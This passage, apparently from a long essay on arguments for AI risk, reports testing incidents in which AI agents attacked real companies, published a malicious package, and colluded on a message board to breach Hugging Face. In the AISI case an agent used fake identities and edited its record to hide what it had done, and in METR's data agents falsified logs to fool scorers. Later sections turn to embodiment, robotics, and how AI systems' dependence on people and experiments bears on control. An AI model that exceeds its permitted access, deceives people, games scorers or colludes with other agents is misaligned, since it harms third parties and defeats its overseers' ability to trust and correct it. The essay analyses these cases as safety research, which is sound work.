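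Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had left a connection open. The classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse were off, but the models still had their safety training.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional target company that happened to share its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and broke in. It took credentials and got access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

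In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Early in the run, it had written that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. The package was available for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

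In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

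### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' classifiers switched off. The agents' only task was to solve a challenge inside the simulated network, but AISI had given them internet access so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations.

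Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created several fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

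AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The maintainer had caught the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent testing organisation disclosed further cases the same day.

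### What the cases have in common

People made ordinary mistakes in all three cases. OpenAI gave many of its agents the same credentials for the package server. Anthropic and Irregular didn't check whether the test machines could reach the internet. AISI relied on general security monitoring and had nobody watching the test as it ran.

The agents were also wrong about their situation. Claude treated real companies as part of an exercise, OpenAI's agents expected a check that didn't exist, and a faulty prompt led some of AISI's agents to conclude that they could solve the task only by breaking its limits. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had been unclear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

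Clearer instructions and correct information would probably have prevented some of the attacks, but not all. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Some of AISI's agents exceeded their limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI's agents had instructions from ExploitGym to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their task and unethical. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them took part.

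Most of this behaviour is easy to explain as an attempt to pass the test. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could give several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Anthropic saw no evidence in its cases that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

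OpenAI's training had also rewarded this kind of conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that such cheating and attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common during the training that produced the internal research model. The developers were trying to reward persistence at difficult tasks, but their scoring could not always distinguish legitimate solutions from those obtained by breaking into a system.

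### Security failures or evidence for the theory?

One can read these incidents as ordinary security failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, and points out that Claude used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. On this reading, organisations should apply familiar remedies, such as giving software only the access it needs, separating their systems properly and making sure that someone acts on alarms.

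These measures would have helped a great deal, but the agents' decision to attempt the breach was also a problem, and poor security doesn't explain it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Much of what the agents did fits instrumental convergence. They collected credentials, internet access and administrator rights because these might help them pass a test. The cases also fit Gallow's point that whether power is worth pursuing depends on what an agent must give up to get it. Exposed credentials meant that attacking Hugging Face took little effort, and an agent with an impossible task and plenty of computing time had few better options. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board and join the attack when their tasks were harder or they reasoned for longer.

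The agents' behaviour is much weaker evidence for self-preservation. On OpenAI's message board, agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their scores, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. One wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but appears to have decided to go ahead. This is compatible with Bostrom's version of the theory, in which software with many copies may have little reason to protect any particular one. For example, the agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. Still, someone who expected each agent to protect itself would have been wrong about many of these agents.

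There is also little evidence that the agents resisted correction. When Hugging Face locked them out, some wrote that they would wait, and one told the others that a credential no longer worked. Anthropic reports that Claude never copied itself out of a test environment or deliberately tried to escape from one. An agent that could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there would be much harder to stop. Uuk and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether models can do this, and the three incidents add little evidence either way.

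The evidence of concealment is more worrying. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of the agent's actions. All the examples came from small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But people investigating an incident rely on the same records. AISI's case went further, because the agent tried to deceive a real person and hide what it had done. AISI isn't sure how far the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

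This uncertainty makes the incidents harder to interpret, but it doesn't make such an agent much safer. If a model attacks whatever it takes to be a simulation, its safety depends on how well it can tell a simulation from a real system, and Mythos 5 got this wrong for an entire run.

The incidents therefore support part of premise 3 in the five-step argument, which holds that capable systems may pursue unintended ends and resist correction. The agents used means that nobody had intended, on a large scale and sometimes knowingly. There is much less evidence that they would have resisted attempts to stop them. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. On the scale that Uuk and colleagues cite, the attack on Hugging Face probably counts as a "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but can be stopped.

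### Do violations rise with capability?

More capable agents can do more harm even if they are no more likely to break rules. If agents keep attempting attacks in 1 percent of their runs, but the share of attempts that succeed rises from 5 to 50 percent, successful attacks become ten times as common.

To find out whether the inclination also changes, researchers have to give different models the same test. In AISI's 122 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than one time in fifty if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models had only about nine runs each, and a model that takes unsanctioned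 action in a fifth of its runs would still have a 13 percent chance of taking none in nine runs. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also come from different developers, so differences in training could explain the gap between them as easily as differences in capability.

In Anthropic's three cases, the oldest model continued after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped, though only after going further than Anthropic wanted. This may be a sign that more advanced models behave better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from it, since the models faced different situations and the cases weren't designed as a comparison.

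The Hugging Face attack suggests that the kind of training may matter more than overall capability. OpenAI describes its internal research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the internal model accounted for nearly all the agents involved. Its training in persistence and teamwork could explain the difference, but it could also have been run many more times. Outsiders can't calculate how often each model took part without knowing how many times it was run.

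The conditions a model runs under seem to have an even larger effect. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that giving models the harness and instructions that customers get could cut the rate of attacks on systems outside their ExploitGym task more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined.

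By comparison, the violation rates of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed about sevenfold in AISI's runs. If OpenAI's figures are right, a more capable model with its safeguards on could commit far fewer violations than a weaker model without them. But OpenAI produced these figures itself, from models already caught committing violations. A more capable model might find ways around the same safeguards, and developers will still want to test models without them.

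It is not yet clear whether violations rise with capability when training and safeguards stay the same. But the evidence suggests that developers can change the violation rate by much more than it varied between models in AISI's test.

### How common are violations?

The three incidents give very different rates.

| Tests | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 122 | 10 | 8% |
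| OpenAI, July | tens of thousands | about 700 | roughly 1–4% |
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

AISI's share, the highest, is nearly two thousand times Anthropic's, the lowest, but that ratio doesn't measure how much worse AISI's agents behaved. AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which access might have been possible, and Claude may have had no real target within reach in most of those runs. OpenAI's agents recruited one another, so their 700 runs are closer to one large event than to 700 separate decisions to attack.

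None of these rates measures how often agents break the rules in ordinary use. Safeguards are normally on then and tasks rarely call for hacking, but agents also run far more often than in tests. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. That is somewhat reassuring, but the absence of reports is weak evidence, because neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed that Claude had broken in.

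Estimating how often agents act without permission in ordinary use would require counting all agent runs and reliably searching them for violations. Agents run so often that even a very low rate could mean many incidents.

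## Does the lack of a body limit what AI systems can do?

The objection that AI systems have no bodies combines two claims. The first is that general intelligence can't develop without a body. If so, capability would stop rising at some point and premise 1 would fail. The second, which challenges premise 2, is that a system without a body has little power over the world, however intelligent it is. The first claim has mostly failed as a prediction. The second is stronger, but an AI system's lack of a body protects people less than it seems to.

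### Does general intelligence need a body?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the 1960s and 1970s, which tried to capture intelligence in explicit facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people handle most situations through skills they can't put into words, and that these skills come from living in the world with a body. He expected that rule-based programs would never gain common sense, and they largely didn't. Today's language models support his criticism of rules, because they learn from examples instead of hand-written rules, but they don't support his claim about the body, because they learn without one.

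The roboticist Rodney Brooks turned a similar view into a research programme. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", under which an intelligent system must draw all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output did not count. His robot Allen had three layers of simple behaviour: avoiding obstacles, wandering at random and heading for distant places. Together, these made Allen look purposeful, though it had no detailed internal map of the room. Brooks developed the idea in a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, which Jordanous (2020) calls seminal in a retrospective.

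Brooks's main argument came from evolution. If the 3.5 billion years since the first cells were a single day, humans would appear about a minute before midnight, and writing in the last eighth of a second. He concluded that language and reasoning must be "rather simple" once a creature can move, sense and survive. He rejected the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and researchers could start with them, because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own.

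Brooks has spent much of his career on the idea that true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes it. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) describes a plan for a robot that would learn to "think" by building on bodily experience, but no robot has reached advanced reasoning that way. Language models have developed in nearly the reverse order. They acquired language, mathematics and programming first, and engineers are now connecting them to robots. A defender of Brooks's idea could answer that text records the experience of people who had bodies. That is fair, but it means a machine can draw on their experience instead of having its own.

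Hans Moravec, another roboticist, observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, gives little support to the first claim, although people often cite it in support of Brooks. If reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement, they may learn to reason without mastering the other two. The paradox has been a good predictor of which skills machines would master first. AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while robots still often fail to fit one object into another. The exception is perception, since models now recognise and describe images well.

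The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more specific argument in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus listens in. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no useful answer because it never learned what the words refer to. Bender and Koller sent the islander's request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies.

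Later models, still trained mostly on text, answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller's claim was only about meaning, which they defined as a relation between language and something outside it, so they could accept that the answers are good and still deny that the model understands them. The good answers are what matter for control. Current models also learn from images and from trial and error, which makes them less like the octopus, but neither requires a body.

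A 2022 experiment suggests how a system could learn about a world it has never seen. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Othello is a very easy case, though, because the list of moves fully determines the position, and no text describes a physical place such as a kitchen that completely.

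Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reached the strongest conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system of brain, body and surroundings, that mathematics can't model such systems accurately enough to reproduce them, and that computers can only run mathematical models. From this they conclude that machines will never master open-ended human conversation. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and its conversation, despite obvious faults, was much better than their argument would suggest. The weak step is the assumption that a machine has to reproduce the human system to match what it does, since chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling anyone's brain.

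### LeCun's argument about world models

Yann LeCun's objection is more moderate and harder to dismiss. He thinks a system needs a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, and must learn this model from richer data than text, mainly video. He compares a language model with a four-year-old child, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes. The text used to train a large model amounts to about the same number of bytes, and would take a person many thousands of years to read.

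The comparison shows that children learn about the physical world from data that text-trained models lack, but not that the models can't learn the same things another way. In a 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. He doubted that any text explained this or that even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would learn it. Within about a year, language models could correctly answer the question of what happens to the object.

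Tests that used video gave him more support. IntPhys 2, a benchmark that Meta published in June 2025, shows short scenes, some of which break a basic physical rule, for instance by making an object vanish. People scored almost perfectly, while most models scored near chance. Those models are now about 18 months old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026. The scores do show that a model can describe physical rules in words long before it can recognise a violation in a video.

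Robotics research from late 2026 suggests that robots still struggle with precise geometry. In *Beyond Which* (2026), a robot's success rate at inserting one object into another rose from 35 to 55 percent after information about distance and shape was added to its model. The same robot could pick out the right block among several 90 percent of the time. In *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot completed six of nine unfamiliar instructions with help from a network that infers three-dimensional structure from pictures, compared with four without it. Nine instructions are too few to prove much, but the network had learned geometry from images, so closing even this gap may not require bodily experience.

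The first claim therefore gives little reason to expect limits on AI systems' reasoning, programming or persuasion. LeCun may still be right that today's methods learn physical intuition inefficiently. A system without that intuition will be worse at designing machines or directing robots, but it could still be very hard to control.

### Acting through other people

An AI system with no body can already do a great deal through software alone, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. It can also get physical tasks done by asking or paying people to do them. Suppose an agent manages servers, and one needs a new cooling fan. The agent finds the part number, orders the fan with a company card and files a request with the data centre, and a technician installs it. The agent doesn't have to deceive or even persuade anyone, because everyone involved is just doing their job.

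By 2023, AI systems could hire people in a limited way. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model, with researchers' help, asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

In Project Vend, an experiment from spring 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and wrote to customers, and it could ask the staff of a partner company to refill the shelves for an hourly fee. It lost money, partly because it sold goods for less than they cost. It also once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Because people did the physical work when the model asked, the lack of a body hurt the shop less than poor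 business judgment, a kind of ability that has improved since.

The second claim is therefore wrong if it means that a system without a body can't affect the physical world. The claim is right that such a system needs someone's cooperation. People can refuse or ask awkward questions, and they work at human speed.

### What still needs hands

Manufacturing depends heavily on people, even in factories full of machines. *Press Releases* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, reports that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. That is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has the highest density, with one for every nine. Most of these robots repeat a fixed movement that engineers have set up, and people install, supply and repair them. Similarly,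 laboratory machines can move standard samples, but people still prepare unusual ones and sort out what goes wrong.

AI systems also need people to maintain the computers they run on. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports that a training run on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the restarts and could work around broken chips, but people had to replace them.

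This dependence takes effect slowly. If 6 percent of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be running after 11 years. Pumps, fans and power equipment would probably give out much sooner. But the people who control the electricity supply can stop the machines within minutes.

### How robots learn to act

Robots could eventually replace the people in these chains. The leading approach uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers train on sequences of language, images and robot movements. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that these models output commands for a robot much as a language model outputs words.

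π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026, works roughly as follows. It receives pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the plate". From these it calculates the next 50 small movements, which on most of the company's robots last about a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then calculates a new set from fresh pictures. The loop is much like an agent's harness, except that a mistake may leave a broken plate.

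Tasks it has no examples of are the hardest for such a model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning the ability to combine skills learned separately. In one test, the company told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The engineers had collected no demonstrations of this task, and a long search of the training data turned up only a few loosely related episodes. The robot did part of the job after some false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and after several such sessions, the engineers could train a second model to give the step-by-step instructions.

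In another test, π0.7 folded shirts with a heavy industrial robot, though the company had no examples of that robot folding laundry. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for ten experienced human operators controlling that robot remotely for the first time. The company chose these tasks itself, so the results may overstate the model's ability. The results still count against Brooks's view that knowledge has to come from a robot's own sensors, because the company thinks π0.7's knowledge of air fryers came partly from text and images on the web.

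In other recent experiments, robots' success rates with unfamiliar objects varied widely. The robot in *Spatial Representation Distillation* succeeded between 40 and 80 percent of the time, depending on the object. *VLaRL* (2026) added small corrections, learned in simulation, to the movements of an existing model. Success at pushing blocks of new shapes rose from 16 to 23 out of 40 attempts. Success at stacking cups of new colours rose from 22 to 25, a gain that could easily be chance.

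*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a stronger result of 82.5 percent on longer tasks outside the training conditions, compared with 47.5 percent for a comparison model. But the score gives partial credit for each completed step. On a task with three independent steps, a model with that score would finish the whole task only 56 percent of the time.

Lian, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Reflective VLA*, attribute part of the problem to most VLAs choosing each movement from the current view alone. If the arm misses a cup, for example, such a model can't easily distinguish a shifted camera from an arm that moves differently than in training. Also giving the model a record of its recent actions and their results raised its success rate in altered test environments by 4 to 5 percentage points.

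### Does more robot data help in a predictable way?

The evidence for scaling laws is much thinner for robots than for language models. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that a robot's performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different environments and objects in its training data. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Robots trained on data that four people gathered in one afternoon succeeded about 90 percent of the time in unfamiliar places, but only on the tasks those people had demonstrated.

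Physical Intelligence also found that π0.7 kept improving with more data, even when the average quality fell, as long as each example was labeled for quality. Without the labels, more data could make the model worse. These results concern particular tasks and training methods, and nobody has shown that a single curve predicts general physical skill as well as scaling laws predict loss.

Variety in robot training data is probably a tighter limit than quantity. A thousand robots running 16 hours a day record as many hours in one day as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. But if they all sort parcels, the model learns very little from most of those hours. Developers could train language models on text that billions of people had already written about almost everything, and no comparable record of robot movements exists.

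### How many humanoid robots are at work?

Humanoid robots attract the most attention because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. Estimates of the number shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two.

| Who counted | What they counted | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | worldwide | over 22,000 |
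| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese companies only | over 30,000 |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | China only | over 40,000 |

The first three figures come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the last comes from 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Counterpoint's figure was nearly four times as high as a year earlier. Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

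Sales counts also depend on how a humanoid is defined. IFR counted only about 7,000 sales in 2025, because it left out consumer and military models and required robots to operate autonomously. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cites a figure of 14,400 for Chinese producers alone that year.

Shipments are also a poor measure of useful work. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data, according to IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller. Carmakers were testing a handful or a few dozen in each plant. Vedomosti attributes most of the growth in 2026 to service jobs in places such as shops and theme parks, while factory and warehouse projects remain mainly experimental.

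Robots do best at narrow, repetitive jobs. *IFR*, an article on humanoid sales in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a robot at the Chinese battery maker CATL that fits connectors with over 99 percent accuracy and has replaced manual labour at that step. At exactly 99 percent, a robot that fits a connector every ten seconds would still make between three and four mistakes an hour that someone would have to correct. A Physical Intelligence customer quoted on the company's website reports clear gains with each new model but still employs a remote team to step in when robots get stuck.

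### How far robots lag behind software

Robots are improving quickly, but they lag behind software agents. No organisation publishes a time horizon for robots comparable to METR's, so only a crude comparison is possible. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that let its robots do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Software agents passed a ten-minute horizon between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, which would put robots between 15 months and three years behind. The real gap is probably larger, because the company selected the tasks, and the ten minutes measure how long the slow robots took, while METR's horizons measure how long a skilled person would take.

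Robots will not necessarily repeat software agents' rapid progress a few years later, because they lack the ready-made data that language models had and each new robot has to be manufactured. Bank of America forecasts that 1.2 million humanoids will ship in 2030, up from 90,000 in 2026. That implies shipments doubling about every 13 months, far slower than the recent growth of software agents' time horizons. But a better model can be installed on robots already in use, so physical capability could rise much faster than the number of machines.

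### What dependence on people means for control

AI systems depend on people for physical work, which is an obstacle to the most extreme outcomes. A system that turned openly against people would lose the workers who run the power stations and make the chips, and no robots now available could replace them. As long as that remains true, permanent loss of control, Carlsmith's fifth premise, is less likely.

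A system's dependence on people does much less to prevent milder losses of control, because the people it depends on may not be the people responsible for it. The technician who replaces a fan doesn't know which programs run on the server, and the electricity company serves the whole building. They could stop a harmful system, but only if someone tells them it is harmful and they are willing to shut down everything else that shares the hardware. They may hesitate if a hospital or a bank relies on the same computers.

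The protection will also weaken as robots improve. How long a data centre and its power supply could keep running with nobody on site would be a better measure of this than the number of robots sold, which is a poor one.

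## Does limited access to the world hold AI systems in check?

An AI system can learn about the world and act on it only through the channels it has, which may limit even a very capable system. Some problems require experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is, and nobody has to enforce that limit. The people responsible for a system can also refuse to connect it to things, but this limit lasts only as long as they keep refusing.

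### Can a system think its way to an answer?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without work in the world. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he objected to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some by email and has a working nanomachine days later. He argued that no amount of thought about the existing literature would reveal how a cell ages, because nobody has collected the necessary data. Experiments on living things take at least days, and often years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but someone has to check it against the real one. Kelly (2017) later wrote that he saw no evidence for five assumptions behind the idea of superhuman AI, including that it could solve most of our problems.

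The part of the scenario about proteins has largely come true, in a way that supports both sides. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, can often predict a protein's shape within hours, about as accurately as laboratory methods that may take months. But the software could replace further experiments because its developers had trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories over half a century.

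The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is always part of a broader system that includes a body and a culture, so a "brain in jar" can't become arbitrarily intelligent on its own. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern, while our world has many patterns. One of his examples is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can learn any bias from the flips, so it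 is more general than one that always gives heads a probability of 73 percent. A person is more general still, because they can also notice when heads and tails alternate.

That is a good answer to the theorem, but the coin also illustrates Kelly's point. Telling a 73 percent bias from a 70 percent bias with reasonable confidence takes roughly 900 flips. At one flip a day, that is about two and a half years, and a cleverer observer couldn't get the answer much sooner from the same flips.

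### What slows down a fast thinker

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to bring enormous progress but thinks the outside world will slow it down. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He listed five factors that limit how much more intelligence can help, much as a shortage of planes limits how much more pilots can help an air force: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from people, and physical laws.

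The speed of the outside world matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If a project needs 12 experiments in a row and each involves growing cells for a month, the project takes a year even if the researchers plan every experiment instantly. Missing data can stop progress altogether. Amodei notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

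Intrinsic complexity limits prediction in chaotic systems, where small errors grow rapidly. If a forecast starts with an error of one millionth of the possible range and the error doubles every day, after 20 days the error covers the whole range and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is mainly about constraints that come from people. They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through society as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods need not have sudden effects. Factories, for example, gained little from electric power for decades,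 until owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how people worked.

In risky fields, organisations also need time to find out whether a system works. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had spotted the illness first. Greater intelligence might have helped catch that mistake earlier, but a hospital would still want a trial before trusting the tool.

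### If thinking took no time

Suppose a research project takes ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up each half.

| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 1× |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 6 months | 5 years | 5.5 years | 1.8× |
| Thinking is instantaneous | 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 2× |
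| The project also needs half as many experiments in a row | 0 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 4× |
| Each experiment also takes half as long | 0 | 15 months | 15 months | 8× |

Making thought instantaneous only doubles the speed. Kelly's argument depends on the third row. Most replies to him concern the last two rows, because better thinking can also reduce the time spent on experiments.

Running tests in parallel can save a lot of time. Suppose chemists are looking for the one sample in 4,096 that contains an active substance, they can mix samples, and each test takes a month. If they run one test at a time, each on a mixture of half the remaining candidates, they will find the sample in a year. If they can run 64 tests at once, they can test 64 mixtures of 64 samples each in the first month, then test every sample from the active mixture separately in the second. This takes 128 tests instead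 of 12 but finishes ten months sooner. Extra copies of an AI system would help to plan such a search, but the laboratory would also need more equipment, and the search would still take at least a month however many copies or how much equipment it had.

Simulation can remove the wait if the simulator is accurate. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at the board game Go in three days by playing against itself. The rules of Go fully define the game, so a simulated game is the same as a real one. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such systems with self-driving cars, which also improved through a feedback loop but took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let cars learn from millions of real crashes.

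Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of the limits over time, for instance by developing tests on cells that replace tests on animals. He thinks major biological discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were more good researchers, and he notes that people knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for about 25 years before anyone made it into a gene-editing tool. Thought was the bottleneck for at least that one important discovery, though famous discoveries are probably a biased sample. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter went further and doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable.

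### Evidence from laboratories

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI advice helps beginners in a real laboratory. The advice had little effect on whether they finished their tasks. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor and had to choose their own materials.

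Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without (6.6 percent). More of those with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), though chance could explain this gap. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. The models often gave wrong sequences when people had to work out which pieces of DNA to join. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

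The models may still have helped people in the trial. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A pooled analysis of all the tasks suggested that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, and 40 percent of the people who had them never uploaded a picture for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

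An AI system that directs trained staff or machines isn't limited by a beginner's manual skill. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it designed chemical mixtures for making a protein without living cells. The laboratory tested over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the best one made the protein for 40 percent less than the previous record. As in the example with the samples, the strategy was to run thousands of tests at once and few rounds in a row. But the experiment involved a single protein, the two companies reported on their own work, and people still had to handle the materials.

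Other researchers have shortened the wait for each result. Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University runs a robotic laboratory that used to let each chemical reaction settle before measuring it. In 2025 the group reported that varying the ingredients continuously and measuring every half second produced at least ten times as much data in the same time.

Long experiments are harder to avoid. Also in 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had identified an existing eye drug, ripasudil, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. The project took about two and a half months from idea to paper. But the drug was tested on cells, and a clinical trial to find out whether it helps patients would take years.

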